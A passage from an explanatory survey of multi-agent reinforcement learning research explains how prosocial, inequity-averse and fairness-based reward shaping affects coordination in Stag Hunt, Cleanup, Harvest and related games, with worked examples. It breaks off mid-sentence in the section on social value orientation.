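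In a symmetric game with two actions, the equilibrium with the larger basin is called *risk-dominant*. Foraging is risk-dominant when p* is above 0.5, and hunting when it is below (a footnote in the paper mistakenly reverses these). Peysakhovich and Lerer cite earlier work showing that large evolving populations with rare mutations end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff.

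Policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to raise expected reward, have the same problem. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper bound on the probability that such learners find mutual hunting from a random start. In terms of the threshold, the bound is 1 − (p*)², which is 44 per cent in the example and under 4 per cent with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −50. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, for penalties from −5 to −100. The agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

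### What changes when an agent cares about its partner

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on the weighted average from the previous section, with weight k on the partner's payoff. They call an agent with k = 0.5 fully prosocial and one with k = 1 selfless.

At k = 0.5, mutual hunting is still worth 2 to the agent and mutual foraging 1. If only one of the two agents hunts, the agent's training reward is the mean of −2 and 1, or −0.5, whichever one hunts. Hunting instead of foraging now gains the agent 2.5 if its partner hunts (2 instead of −0.5) and loses it 1.5 if its partner forages (−0.5 instead of 1). The threshold is therefore 1.5/(2.5 + 1.5) = 0.375, half the threshold for a selfish agent.

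The general formula is

p* = [(m − g) − k × (c − g)] / (h − c + m − g)

and the same numbers give (3 − 0.5 × 3)/4 = 0.375. The threshold falls for two reasons. The agent gives less weight to its own loss from being gored, and it now counts the partner's loss when it leaves the partner to hunt alone. If both agents have k = 0.5, hunting is risk-dominant in every generalized Stag Hunt, however heavy the penalty. The two ways of failing to coordinate are then worth the same to each agent, so only the comparison between h and m matters.

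Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1 states that the basin of mutual hunting grows with either player's k. It also states that there is a level of k, above 0 and at most 1, at which one such agent is enough to make mutual hunting the only attractor, leaving aside starting points at the very edge, such as complete certainty that the partner will forage. Setting p* to zero gives this level as

k = (m − g) / (c − g)

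This is the fear threshold from the previous section in different notation. When c = m, as in their experiments, a lone hunter doesn't raise its partner's payoff and the threshold is 1, so an agent with k = 0.5 makes mutual hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, where h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, the threshold is only 1/3. A lone hunter in that game raises the forager's payoff from 1 to 3, so a prosocial agent has a reason to hunt even if it expects its partner to forage.

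*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives an independent check on this formula from a model of evolving populations. In its Stag Hunt, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 0.9 for defecting on a cooperator and −0.6 for cooperating alone. When players add 0.2 times their partner's payoff to their own, full cooperation and full defection are both stable. At a weight of 0.8, full defection is unstable. It becomes unstable above a weight of two thirds, where −0.6 + 0.9 × weight reaches zero. Because the player's own payoff keeps a weight of 1, this threshold corresponds to k = 0.4, the value the theorem gives (0.6/1.5).

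A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric games with more than two actions, provided that every pair of actions forms a generalized Stag Hunt and that both players choose the same action in every equilibrium without randomising. If either agent has a high enough k, the better action in each pair becomes at least as good for that agent as the other, whatever its partner does. That agent therefore chooses the best action overall, and its partner does best by choosing the same one.

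### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Earlier work had shown that the basin of attraction of mutual hunting changes when both agents maximise their joint reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the case of a designer who controls only one agent and may care only about that agent's payoff.

The prosocial agent helps because it keeps hunting for longer while its partner is still unconvinced. Suppose each agent moves its belief a tenth of the way towards the other's last action. The first agent starts with a belief of 0.9 that its partner will hunt, and the second, which is selfish, starts at 0.5. If the first agent is also selfish, it hunts alone twice, its belief drops to 0.73, and it stops hunting. If it is prosocial with k = 0.5, it hunts alone for seven rounds. By then the second agent's belief has risen to 0.76, just above its threshold, and both hunt from the eighth round.

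The prosocial agent does much worse at first, earning −14 over the seven rounds, while a selfish agent in its place would have earned 1 (−2 twice and then 1 five times). But from then on it gets 2 per round instead of 1, so it catches up after 15 rounds of joint hunting and then stays ahead. So if the game lasts long enough, a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff has a reason to make it prosocial. However, if the first agent had also started at 50 per cent, it would have given up after three rounds, and both would have ended up foraging.

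For policy gradient learners, each agent's initial probability of hunting plays the part of the other's belief. In the simplified gradient rule that Tang and colleagues analyse, a pair ends up hunting when the sum of these two probabilities exceeds the sum of the two agents' thresholds. If each probability is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, the example payoffs give these results:

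| Pair | Sum of thresholds | Chance of ending up hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| One with k = 0.5 | 1.125 | 38% |
| Both with k = 0.5 | 0.75 | 72% |

All this depends on the partner being able to learn. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with k = 0.5 hunts whatever its partner does. If the partner always forages, the prosocial agent earns 0 each round and the partner earns 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that a designer who expects such a partner should build a selfish agent.

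### Pairs, networks and the weakest link

The first experiment used the two-player game with h = 2 and c = m = 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 300 pairs of policy gradient agents for 400 rounds each in every condition and averaged their behavior over the last 50 rounds. As the penalty for hunting alone grew, selfish pairs were less likely to end up hunting. Prosocial agents did better, and a pair with one prosocial agent did almost as well as a pair with two. The gap between one and two prosocial agents is smaller than in the table above, but these agents used a different update rule, so the figures need not match. Another version of the paper describes runs of 2,000 rounds in which agents chose at random 5 per cent of the time. Pairs with one prosocial agent again did better than selfish pairs.

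They then put five agents on a network. Each round, an agent chose one action and used it in a Stag Hunt with every agent it was connected to. On a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and even several did not always help.

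The thresholds for hunting suggest why. At g = −2, a selfish outer agent on the star hunts once it is more than 75 per cent sure that the centre will hunt. On the full network, the same threshold means that a selfish agent gains by hunting only if all four of its neighbours hunt, and a single prosocial agent is only one of the four. Weighing others' payoffs also changes an agent's own choice less on the full network, because each of its neighbours plays three other games that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose each agent receives the average payoff of its games, and a prosocial agent weighs its own payoff equally with the mean of the other agents' payoffs. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star will then hunt if it expects more than 37.5 per cent of its neighbours to hunt, but one on the full network must expect more than 60 per cent to.

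The weak-link game was harder still. Each player chooses how much effort to make. More effort means a larger deduction from the player's own payoff, and the group's output depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when every agent was prosocial and the rewards for effort were high. An agent that works harder than the least active member takes a larger deduction without helping anyone, so caring about the others gives it no reason to go first.

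### Grid games and Pong

In the remaining experiments, the agents had to learn hunting and foraging as whole policies instead of choosing them as single actions. Three of the games use a 5-by-5 grid, and the fourth is a version of Atari Pong that the agents see only as pixels. The game called Harvest is unrelated to the orchard game of the same name.

| Game | How agents gain by coordinating | What can go wrong |
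|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Stepping on the stag together pays 5 each; a plant pays 1 | An agent that meets the stag alone loses points |
| Harvest | A mature plant pays 2 to both agents, whoever picks it | The other agent may pick it young, for 1 point to itself |
| Escalation | Each step together onto a lit square pays 1 each | If one agent breaks off, the other loses a multiple of the streak's length |
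| Escalation Pong | Each hit of the ball pays 1 to both | If one agent misses, the other loses in proportion to the hits so far |

Training ran for 200,000 episodes in the Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 games in Pong. In every condition, both agents started with random policies and learned by playing each other. In a two-page conference version, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) measured success by the payoff to "our agent" when neither, one or both agents were prosocial.

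As in the small game, agents generally coordinated less when the game was riskier and better when they were prosocial. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can settle on streaks of any length. In the other two games, pairs tended to coordinate either all the time or not at all.

Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but had little effect in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents that move at random often come across mature plants, so when one agent waits, the other easily learns that waiting is worthwhile. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent is likely to meet it alone and be gored, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. When both are prosocial, the agent that is not being chased also has a reason to join in, because it can save its partner from being gored.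 In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with moderate penalties. They almost never stepped on it together by chance, and agents must experience a joint catch before prosocial rewards can make them seek another.

### Where a higher weight backfires

Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against raising k above 0.5, although the theorem might suggest that more concern for others is always better. An agent will give up x points to bring its partner y points if k × y is greater than (1 − k) × x. At k = 0.5, y must be greater than x, so any sacrifice raises the total. At k = 0.9, an agent will give up 5 points to bring its partner 1, which leaves the pair 4 points worse off. In a two-action Stag Hunt, such losses end once the partner learns to hunt too. Larger games may contain situations that are not Stag Hunts, where the agent can keep harming itself and the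 pair.

They also note that, like a team reward, counting others' rewards may slow an agent's training when the agent has little influence on those rewards.

The result for a single prosocial agent does not hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, once one agent reliably hunts, its selfish partner earns more by hunting too (2 instead of 1). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish partner still earns more by defecting, so mutual cooperation requires both agents to have a large enough k. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer ask researchers to distinguish *coordination games*, in which the best outcome is an equilibrium, from social dilemmas, in which it is not. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma includes both.

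### Later tests

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two agents hunted a moving stag or stationary hares on a 4-by-4 grid. Guilt-averse agents learned to hunt the stag together whether they started near the hares or near the stag, while agents without social preferences did not learn to do so if they started near the hares.

Reaching the better equilibrium can make agents more dependent on each other. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied agents' risk aversion rather than the weight they gave each other's payoffs. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hares and earned about 20. Adding noise to a partner's behavior sharply reduced the stag hunters' returns, while the hare hunters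 kept most of theirs. Prosocial training leads agents to the same stag-hunting equilibrium, so it may expose them to the same risk.

Tang and colleagues tested shared rewards in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could hunt small scripted cells more efficiently by surrounding them together, but the larger agent could then eat the smaller. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of selfish agents with pairs in which each agent received the mean of both rewards (k = 0.5). They trained each kind of pair three times.

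In the standard version, where an agent loses points when it loses mass, selfish agents scored 1.08 on average, agents with k = 0.25 scored 3.17, and agents with k = 0.5 scored 3.84. Selfish agents caught 0.5 scripted cells per episode with their partner close by, while agents with k = 0.5 caught 2.2. Tang and colleagues then trained the k = 0.5 agents further on their own rewards alone. These agents still caught 2.0 cells per episode this way, and their score rose to 4.34. Prosocial training had led them to a cooperative strategy that they kept when they were selfish again, which would not be expected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

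Sharing rewards was less successful when losing mass carried no penalty. Sharing raised scores from 3.55 to 4.62, but the agents hunted together no more often than selfish ones, which hardly ever did. The pair now lost nothing when the larger agent ate the smaller one, and the larger agent earned points, so the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner to be eaten. Selfish agents trained without a bonus for eating each other did better, scoring 5.97 when tested under the original rules. After further training under those rules, they reached 8.91, nearly twice the score of the agents that shared rewards.

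## Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest

The weighted average in the Stag Hunt experiments rewards an agent for any gain its partner makes, even when the partner is already far ahead. Inequity aversion instead reduces an agent's training reward when it earns less than the others (envy, for short) or more (guilt). Hughes and colleagues took this idea from economics and built it into deep reinforcement learning agents for Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt led groups to clean the river in Cleanup, and envy led them to preserve the orchard in Harvest, though agents lost a lot of reward to fines.

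### Envy and guilt in a single game

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) wanted one model to explain laboratory results that seemed to conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, although a selfish player would accept any positive amount. But in experimental markets, people settle for very unequal deals. In the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round. In another experiment, where players could pay to punish each other, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

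Fehr and Schmidt showed that all of this can happen if some people are selfish and others dislike inequality. With n players, the utility of player i is

u_i = r_i − alpha/(n − 1) × (sum of max(r_j − r_i, 0)) − beta/(n − 1) × (sum of max(r_i − r_j, 0))

where both sums run over the other players. Alpha is the weight on envy and beta the weight on guilt. Suppose three agents earn 10, 6 and 2 points, and each has alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5:

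| Agent | Payoff | Envy | Guilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × (4 + 8)/2 = 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 1 × 4/2 = 2 | 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 × (4 + 8)/2 = 6 | 0 | −4 |

If each agent earned 6 instead, envy and guilt would not reduce anyone's utility, and total utility would rise from 6 to 18. Agent A would still prefer the unequal outcome, which gives it a utility of 7. Each agent compares only its own payoff with the others', so the gap between A and C does not affect B's utility.

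The formula is closely related to the weighted average with weight k on others. When an agent is ahead of everyone else, the formula reduces to (1 − beta) r_i plus beta times the others' mean. This is the weighted average with k = beta, so the agent is generous. When the agent is behind everyone else, the formula reduces to (1 + alpha) r_i minus alpha times the others' mean. Here k = −alpha, so the agent is spiteful and gains when the others lose.

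This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 5 − 5 × beta, so an agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once beta exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for k. But cooperating with a defector yields −5 × alpha, which is always less than the 1 point from mutual defection. A high k therefore makes cooperation dominant, while a high beta only turns the game into a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt likewise conclude from their general model that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players have enough guilt.

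Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to 0 ≤ beta < 1 and beta ≤ alpha. At beta = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At beta = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the gap, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on alpha. A player with alpha = 4 will give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from someone who is ahead. To match how people respond to ultimatum offers, they assume that 30 per cent of people have no envy (alpha = 0) and 10 per cent have an alpha of 4.

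Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with alpha = 5 and beta = 0.05. Their envy weight is higher than that of Fehr and Schmidt's most envious group. Their guilt weight is very small, but it matters more than its size suggests because of how they adapted the formula to games with many steps.

### Comparing earnings over time

In a game with many steps, agents receive their rewards at different moments, so comparing those rewards step by step is misleading. Suppose two agents take turns eating one apple per step. At each step, one agent gets 1 point and the other gets none. The same is true if one agent eats every apple and the other gets none, so a comparison of single steps cannot distinguish the two cases.

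Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each agent has a trace, updated at every step by

e_t = gamma × lambda × e_(t−1) + r_t

where gamma is the discount factor and lambda is a number that the designer chooses. The agent's own reward r_i stays as it is, but the envy and guilt terms use the traces in place of the rewards. With gamma × lambda = 0.95, the traces of two agents who take turns differ by only about 0.5, while a steady eater's trace ends up 20 points above that of a starving agent. Every agent can observe everyone's trace at each step.

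Hughes and colleagues' conference paper and its longer version with an appendix both misprint the guilt term by subtracting the other agent's trace from itself. Du and colleagues print it correctly as max(e_i − e_j, 0).

The trace greatly increases the effect of both weights. If gamma × lambda is 0.95, eating an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace at that step, 0.95 at the next, 0.9025 at the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the agent is ahead of everyone else throughout, a guilt weight of 0.05 takes away 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, which cancels the 1 point it got for the apple. If gamma × lambda is 0.97, the agent loses 1.67 points and would do better to leave the apple. Hughes and colleagues do not report their values of gamma and lambda, so these figures are only illustrations, but any long trace has a similar effect.

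Envy grows by the same factor. In a group of five with gamma × lambda = 0.95, an envious agent loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 points for each apple eaten by an agent that is ahead of it. It loses only 1 point when it uses the fining beam, so it has a strong incentive to fine others.

### Guilty agents in Cleanup, envious agents in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, running 24 copies of each agent in parallel. They compared groups containing guilty agents and groups containing envious agents with selfish A3C agents. They present the results as learning curves rather than a table of final scores.

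In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents achieved a large collective return, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Guilt makes an agent in the orchard lose reward at every step while it is ahead of the others. By trial and error, the agent finds that the fastest way to stop losing reward is to clean the river, because this produces more apples for the others to eat, and it doesn't need to fine anyone. This worked only when most of the group had guilt.

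Envious agents did no better than selfish ones in Cleanup. They could fine agents that stayed in the orchard, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. A fined agent may try something else, but cleaning is only one of its many options.

In Harvest, unlike in Cleanup, envy helped much more than guilt. Guilt only slightly improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability over selfish agents, while envy improved them much more. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard alive, because it fined the agents that ate too much. Guilt is a poor signal because which agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, and this changes quickly, whereas a fine reaches an agent soon after it overeats. Fines may also stop agents from learning to overeat, since an agent usually carries out a new strategy badly at first, and an early fine can outweigh its small gains.

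However, each successful fine removes 51 points, the value of 51 apples, from the collective return, because the target loses 50 and the agent that fires loses 1. Hughes and colleagues write that Harvest groups with envious agents lost huge amounts this way, as the gap between apples eaten and collective return shows. They compare this with laboratory experiments on people, where costly punishment also uses up part of the gains from cooperation.

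Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the agents behave as Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts for people. They put two agents in separate rooms, where each could affect the other only by pressing a button:

- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in one agent's room, and it can send those it has not yet eaten to the other.
- In Give apples, one agent starts with twice as many apples as the other and can create more for the other at no cost to itself.
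- In Take apples, the agent with fewer apples can destroy those that the other has not yet collected, without getting any of them.

A selfish agent has no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the selfish A3C agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in the first two games, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own extrinsic return. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, which reduced the other agent's extrinsic return without raising their own. Envy therefore doesn't inherently raise the group's return. It did in Harvest because the agents that were ahead were often the ones eating too much.

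### The effect of delay

Cleanup and Harvest are both intertemporal dilemmas, in which the harm from selfish behavior comes too late for agents to learn from it easily. Hughes and colleagues argue that envy and guilt provide an earlier signal. A guilty agent loses reward as soon as it gets ahead, and an envious agent has a reason to fine others while they are taking too much. Either way, selfish behavior lowers an agent's reward within a few steps, soon enough for a learning algorithm to link the loss to the behavior easily.

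They tested this by delaying the agents' intrinsic reward, which was a guilt penalty in Cleanup and an envy penalty in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both cases.

The result is evidence that envy and guilt help agents assign credit. A delayed penalty still lowers the total reward for selfish behavior, so the delay should have done less damage if the lower total were enough. But a delay makes any reward harder to learn from, so the test does not show that the agents would have cooperated without a change in incentives. Because envy and guilt are not potential-based, they can change which policies are best as well as how quickly an agent learns about them. The experiment shows that changed incentives are of little use to these agents when the penalties arrive late.

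### How many guilty or envious agents a group needs

In the appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a simple model of why guilt needs many agents and envy can work with few. Suppose that over the next few steps each cooperator earns c and each defector earns d, with d > c. If x of N agents cooperate, the average payoff is d − (d − c) × x/N. A defector is above this average by (d − c) × x/N, so with guilt it earns

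d − beta × (d − c) × x/N

while a cooperator, who is never ahead, still earns c. Cooperation is better when beta × x/N is greater than 1, that is, when

x/N > 1/beta

(The appendix uses alpha for guilt and beta for envy, the reverse of the rest of the paper.)

With beta = 2, for example, an agent does better by cooperating once more than half the group cooperates. Below that level, it does better by defecting, and cooperation breaks down. A group of guilty agents therefore needs enough cooperators at the start. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, which would explain why guilt works in only one of the two games.

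The condition requires beta to be greater than 1, since x/N cannot exceed 1, but Fehr and Schmidt rule out such values. With beta = 0.05, the threshold would be 20 times the size of the group. The model can apply to the agents only because the traces multiply the weight. If agents earn at a steady rate and gamma × lambda = 0.98, a weight of 0.05 acts like 2.5, and two cooperators out of five reach the threshold. At 0.95, it acts like 1, and the group only just reaches the threshold even if everyone cooperates. The model also leaves out that cleaning in Cleanup closes the gap by raising the others' earnings, which is a main reason to clean. In the model, a defector can reduce its guilt only by giving up some of its own payoff.

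Envy lowers a cooperator's training reward, since cooperators are the ones who fall behind. But it also leads them to fine others. If alpha_C stands for what envy costs a cooperator and alpha_D for what the resulting fines cost a defector, the two earn

- cooperator: c − alpha_C × (d − c) × (1 − x/N)
- defector: d − alpha_D × (d − c) × (1 − x/N)

Cooperation is better when (alpha_D − alpha_C) × (1 − x/N) is greater than 1. If alpha_D exceeds alpha_C by 2, this is true as long as fewer than half the agents cooperate, so a group of defectors moves towards cooperation until about half cooperate. The model assumes, however, that fines hurt defectors more than envy hurts cooperators. Hughes and colleagues do not derive this from the model, but they suggest it might happen in Harvest because cooperative behavior may itself be a way of avoiding the agent that fines, and because enforcers may avoid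 fining each other for fear of retaliation.

Fehr and Schmidt had found a similar pattern in public goods games. In these games, each unit a player contributes returns an amount a < 1 to every player, including the contributor. A player with a + beta below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If more than a(n − 1)/2 of the n players have such a low beta, nobody contributes. With five players and a = 0.5, two such players are enough to end all contributions, however large beta is for the other three.

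Once players can punish each other, a single player may be enough to make everyone contribute. This player must have enough guilt to contribute when the others do, and enough envy to carry out the threat of punishing those who don't. If it costs c to take 1 point from someone else, the second condition is

c < alpha / ((n − 1)(1 + alpha))

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent loses 1 point to fine another agent 50, so c is 0.02. With five agents, any alpha above about 0.09 satisfies the condition, and Hughes and colleagues set alpha to 5. This makes it less surprising that one envious agent prevented the apples in Harvest from running out. It would be a harder test if the fining agent lost more points for the same fine.

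### Exploitable agents and unequal agents

Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt lowers an agent's reward when the agent gets ahead of others, including free-riders, but has no effect when a free-rider gets ahead of the agent. This is why almost the whole group has to be guilty for Cleanup to go well.

The agents are also limited by reacting to outcomes rather than predictions. A trace records what each agent has earned, whether by skill, greed or luck, so it is a poor sign of who is cooperating when chance plays a large part. An agent that finds a rich patch of apples by luck loses reward to guilt, and envious agents may fine it, even if it harvests the patch carefully.

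The designer also has to choose the mix of selfish, guilty and envious agents, and the right mix differs between games. Hughes and colleagues expected the mix to matter most in games where agents have unequal prospects. They searched for good weights by hand, while Wang and colleagues later used an evolutionary process instead.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines such games. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction gets 6 years and the other gets 1. If the prisoner with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, they get 5 and 3 years. The prisoner with the conviction serves longer than the other in every outcome, but defecting on a cooperator reduces the gap from 5 years to 2, so envy gives this prisoner an additional reason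 to defect.

Demir and colleagues found similar problems in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five got 0.5 points per apple and the other five got 1.5. They trained the agents with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind and incurred such heavy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. The high-reward agents scored well on sustainability, but only because the other half of the group was no longer collecting apples.

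They remedy this by scaling each agent's trace to its own range, subtracting the lowest value it has reached so far and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the prison example, scaling each prisoner's sentences to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) gives both prisoners 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so neither has cause for envy or guilt. They also let the designer give larger social weights to agents with more influence on the environment, and they have agents exchange information locally instead of observing everyone's trace. With all three changes, both types of agent took an active part in Harvest and fired at each other less. One weakness is that the scaling uses what an agent has earned, not what it could have earned, so an agent that has never earned much can score highly by earning slightly more than before.

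Unequal rewards do not always lead to such failures. Mohamed and colleagues studied a five-agent version of Cleanup in which apples were worth 2 points to two of the agents. They found that these two ate about as many apples as the others, whichever social preference the group had.

### Combining altruism with fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, by a team at the University of Tokyo, combines a weight on the other agent's payoff with a preference for equality. It appeared in July 2026, but its format is that of the 2022 AAMAS conference, and the methods it compares date from 2022 or earlier. The team calls its reward AFP, for altruistic and fairness preference. For two agents, it is

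u_i = [(1 − k) × R_i^rho + k × R_j^rho]^(1/rho)

where R_i and R_j are positive returns, and rho sets how much the agent values equality. (The team treats negative returns separately.) At rho = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. The paper describes rho = 0 as the case without concern for equality, but in its own formula that case is rho = 1. As rho falls, unequal outcomes count for less.

In Cleanup, the team used k = 0.7 and rho = 0.2. If both agents earn 20, the formula gives 20. If the agent earns 100 and its partner nothing, it gives only 0.2, and if the partner earns 100 and the agent nothing, it gives 16.8. The agent therefore prefers a modest equal outcome to a much larger unequal one, even when its partner earns everything. With the weighted average, the same three outcomes would be worth 20, 30 and 70.

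For each action, AFP counts only the discounted rewards that both agents receive from that step until the end of the episode. A trace, by contrast, penalises an agent for a lead it already had, whatever it does now. The team presents AFP's approach as an answer to the problem that Hughes and colleagues had with outcomes and predictions. But the returns used in training still come from episodes that the agents have played, so they partly depend on luck.

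The team tested AFP in a two-agent Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

| Training reward | Collective return per episode | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
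| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The comparison with the shared mean is the most informative. Agents with that reward are trained to maximise exactly what the second column measures, yet they reached little more than half of AFP's return. In every run, one of them cleaned and the other ate. They cleaned almost as much in total as the AFP agents but got far fewer apples. The shared reward favoured the better outcome, but the agents never learned to reach it. AFP gave the second agent an additional incentive to clean, and the pair found a more productive arrangement. When the beam always worked, however, both AFP agents cleaned in only six runs out of ten.

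Raising k in the formula made agents clean more and share the work better, but at very high values of k, equality and work sharing both collapsed. Lowering rho did not change how much agents cleaned, but it made them divide the work and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest with two agents, AFP agents earned 720 points per episode, against 580 with the shared mean, 490 with selfish agents and 430 with inequity aversion. Altruism accounted for most of the improvement, since agents tended to earn similar amounts anyway. The team ran each method with only one random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Inequity aversion did worse than the results of Hughes and colleagues would suggest, possibly because they used five agents and a different learning algorithm. With only two agents, there is no third agent to benefit when one fines the other.

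The team also reports that AFP agents tend not to punish free-riders. An AFP agent values its partner's gains at every level of inequality, so it has no equivalent of envy. All agents in these experiments had the same preference, so the results do not show how AFP agents would fare with a selfish partner.

### Fitting the guilt weight to people

Researchers found all these weights by searching for the values that worked best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to take the weight from human data instead. They used records of 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes people chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

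Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result reduced people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had made it. The estimated difference was 1.118 points of happiness, with a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44). The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −13 to 16, so the data are too imprecise to establish whether the effect exists or how large it is. They acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty. The original study also recorded brain activity, but Mehta and Shah did not use those recordings to calculate the weight.

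They then trained two agents with PPO on a similar lottery. The agents took turns choosing for both. An agent that chose the lottery lost w times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. This is a different kind of guilt from Fehr and Schmidt's, because it compares the partner's payoff with what the partner could have expected, not with the agent's own payoff. Mehta and Shah compared their estimate with three other values of w:

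| Weight w | Safe choices | Pair's return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |

People chose the safe option 48.4 per cent of the time when choosing for themselves and a partner. The agents with the estimated weight came closest to that rate and also earned the least.

The rise in safe choices follows from the formula. If the two lottery outcomes lie 15 points above and below the average, the partner falls short by 15 half the time, and the agent's expected penalty is 7.5 × w. The agent then takes the lottery only if its average exceeds the safe payment by more than this penalty. Raising w from 1 to 1.118 increases the required difference from 7.5 to about 8.4 points. Some value of w must produce the human rate, but the estimation does not establish that it is 1.118, because that figure measures points of happiness,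 whereas w multiplies lottery winnings. Mehta and Shah trained each condition with a single random seed, so part of the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The human rate is also easy to match. Mehta and Shah measure the match with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and report 0.0012 for their calibrated agents. An agent that ignored the payoffs and tossed a coin would match better, scoring about 0.0005. A stricter test would check whether people and agents choose the safe option in the same lotteries.

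## Populations whose members care about others to different degrees

Hughes and colleagues mixed selfish agents with guilty or envious ones, but all agents of the same type had the same degree of guilt or envy. People vary more than this. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own degree of concern for others and compared these mixed populations with uniform ones. A mixed population got the best result in Cleanup, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mixing was the reason.

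### Given and effective payoffs

McKee and colleagues start from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book. The theory distinguishes a game's *given matrix*, the payoffs set by its rules, from each player's *effective matrix*, that player's own valuations of the same outcomes. Players transform the given matrix into the effective matrix according to their preferences, then choose actions based on the effective matrix. For a learning agent, the given matrix contains extrinsic rewards and the effective matrix contains the rewards used in training.

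In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist who counts only the other player's payoff and a competitor who counts only the difference between the two would face these matrices:

| Outcome | Given payoff | Altruist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

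Cooperation is dominant for the altruist and defection for the competitor.

Kelley and Thibaut also noticed that a pair of altruists can do worse than a pair with only one. When one player acts only for the other's benefit, the second player often does better by looking after itself than by being equally selfless. In Cleanup, for example, two agents that each count only the other's apples may both go to clean the river, so neither collects any apples.

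### Aiming for a ratio

Social value orientation (SVO) is the psychologists' name for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. It can be written as an angle. McKee and colleagues define an agent's reward angle as

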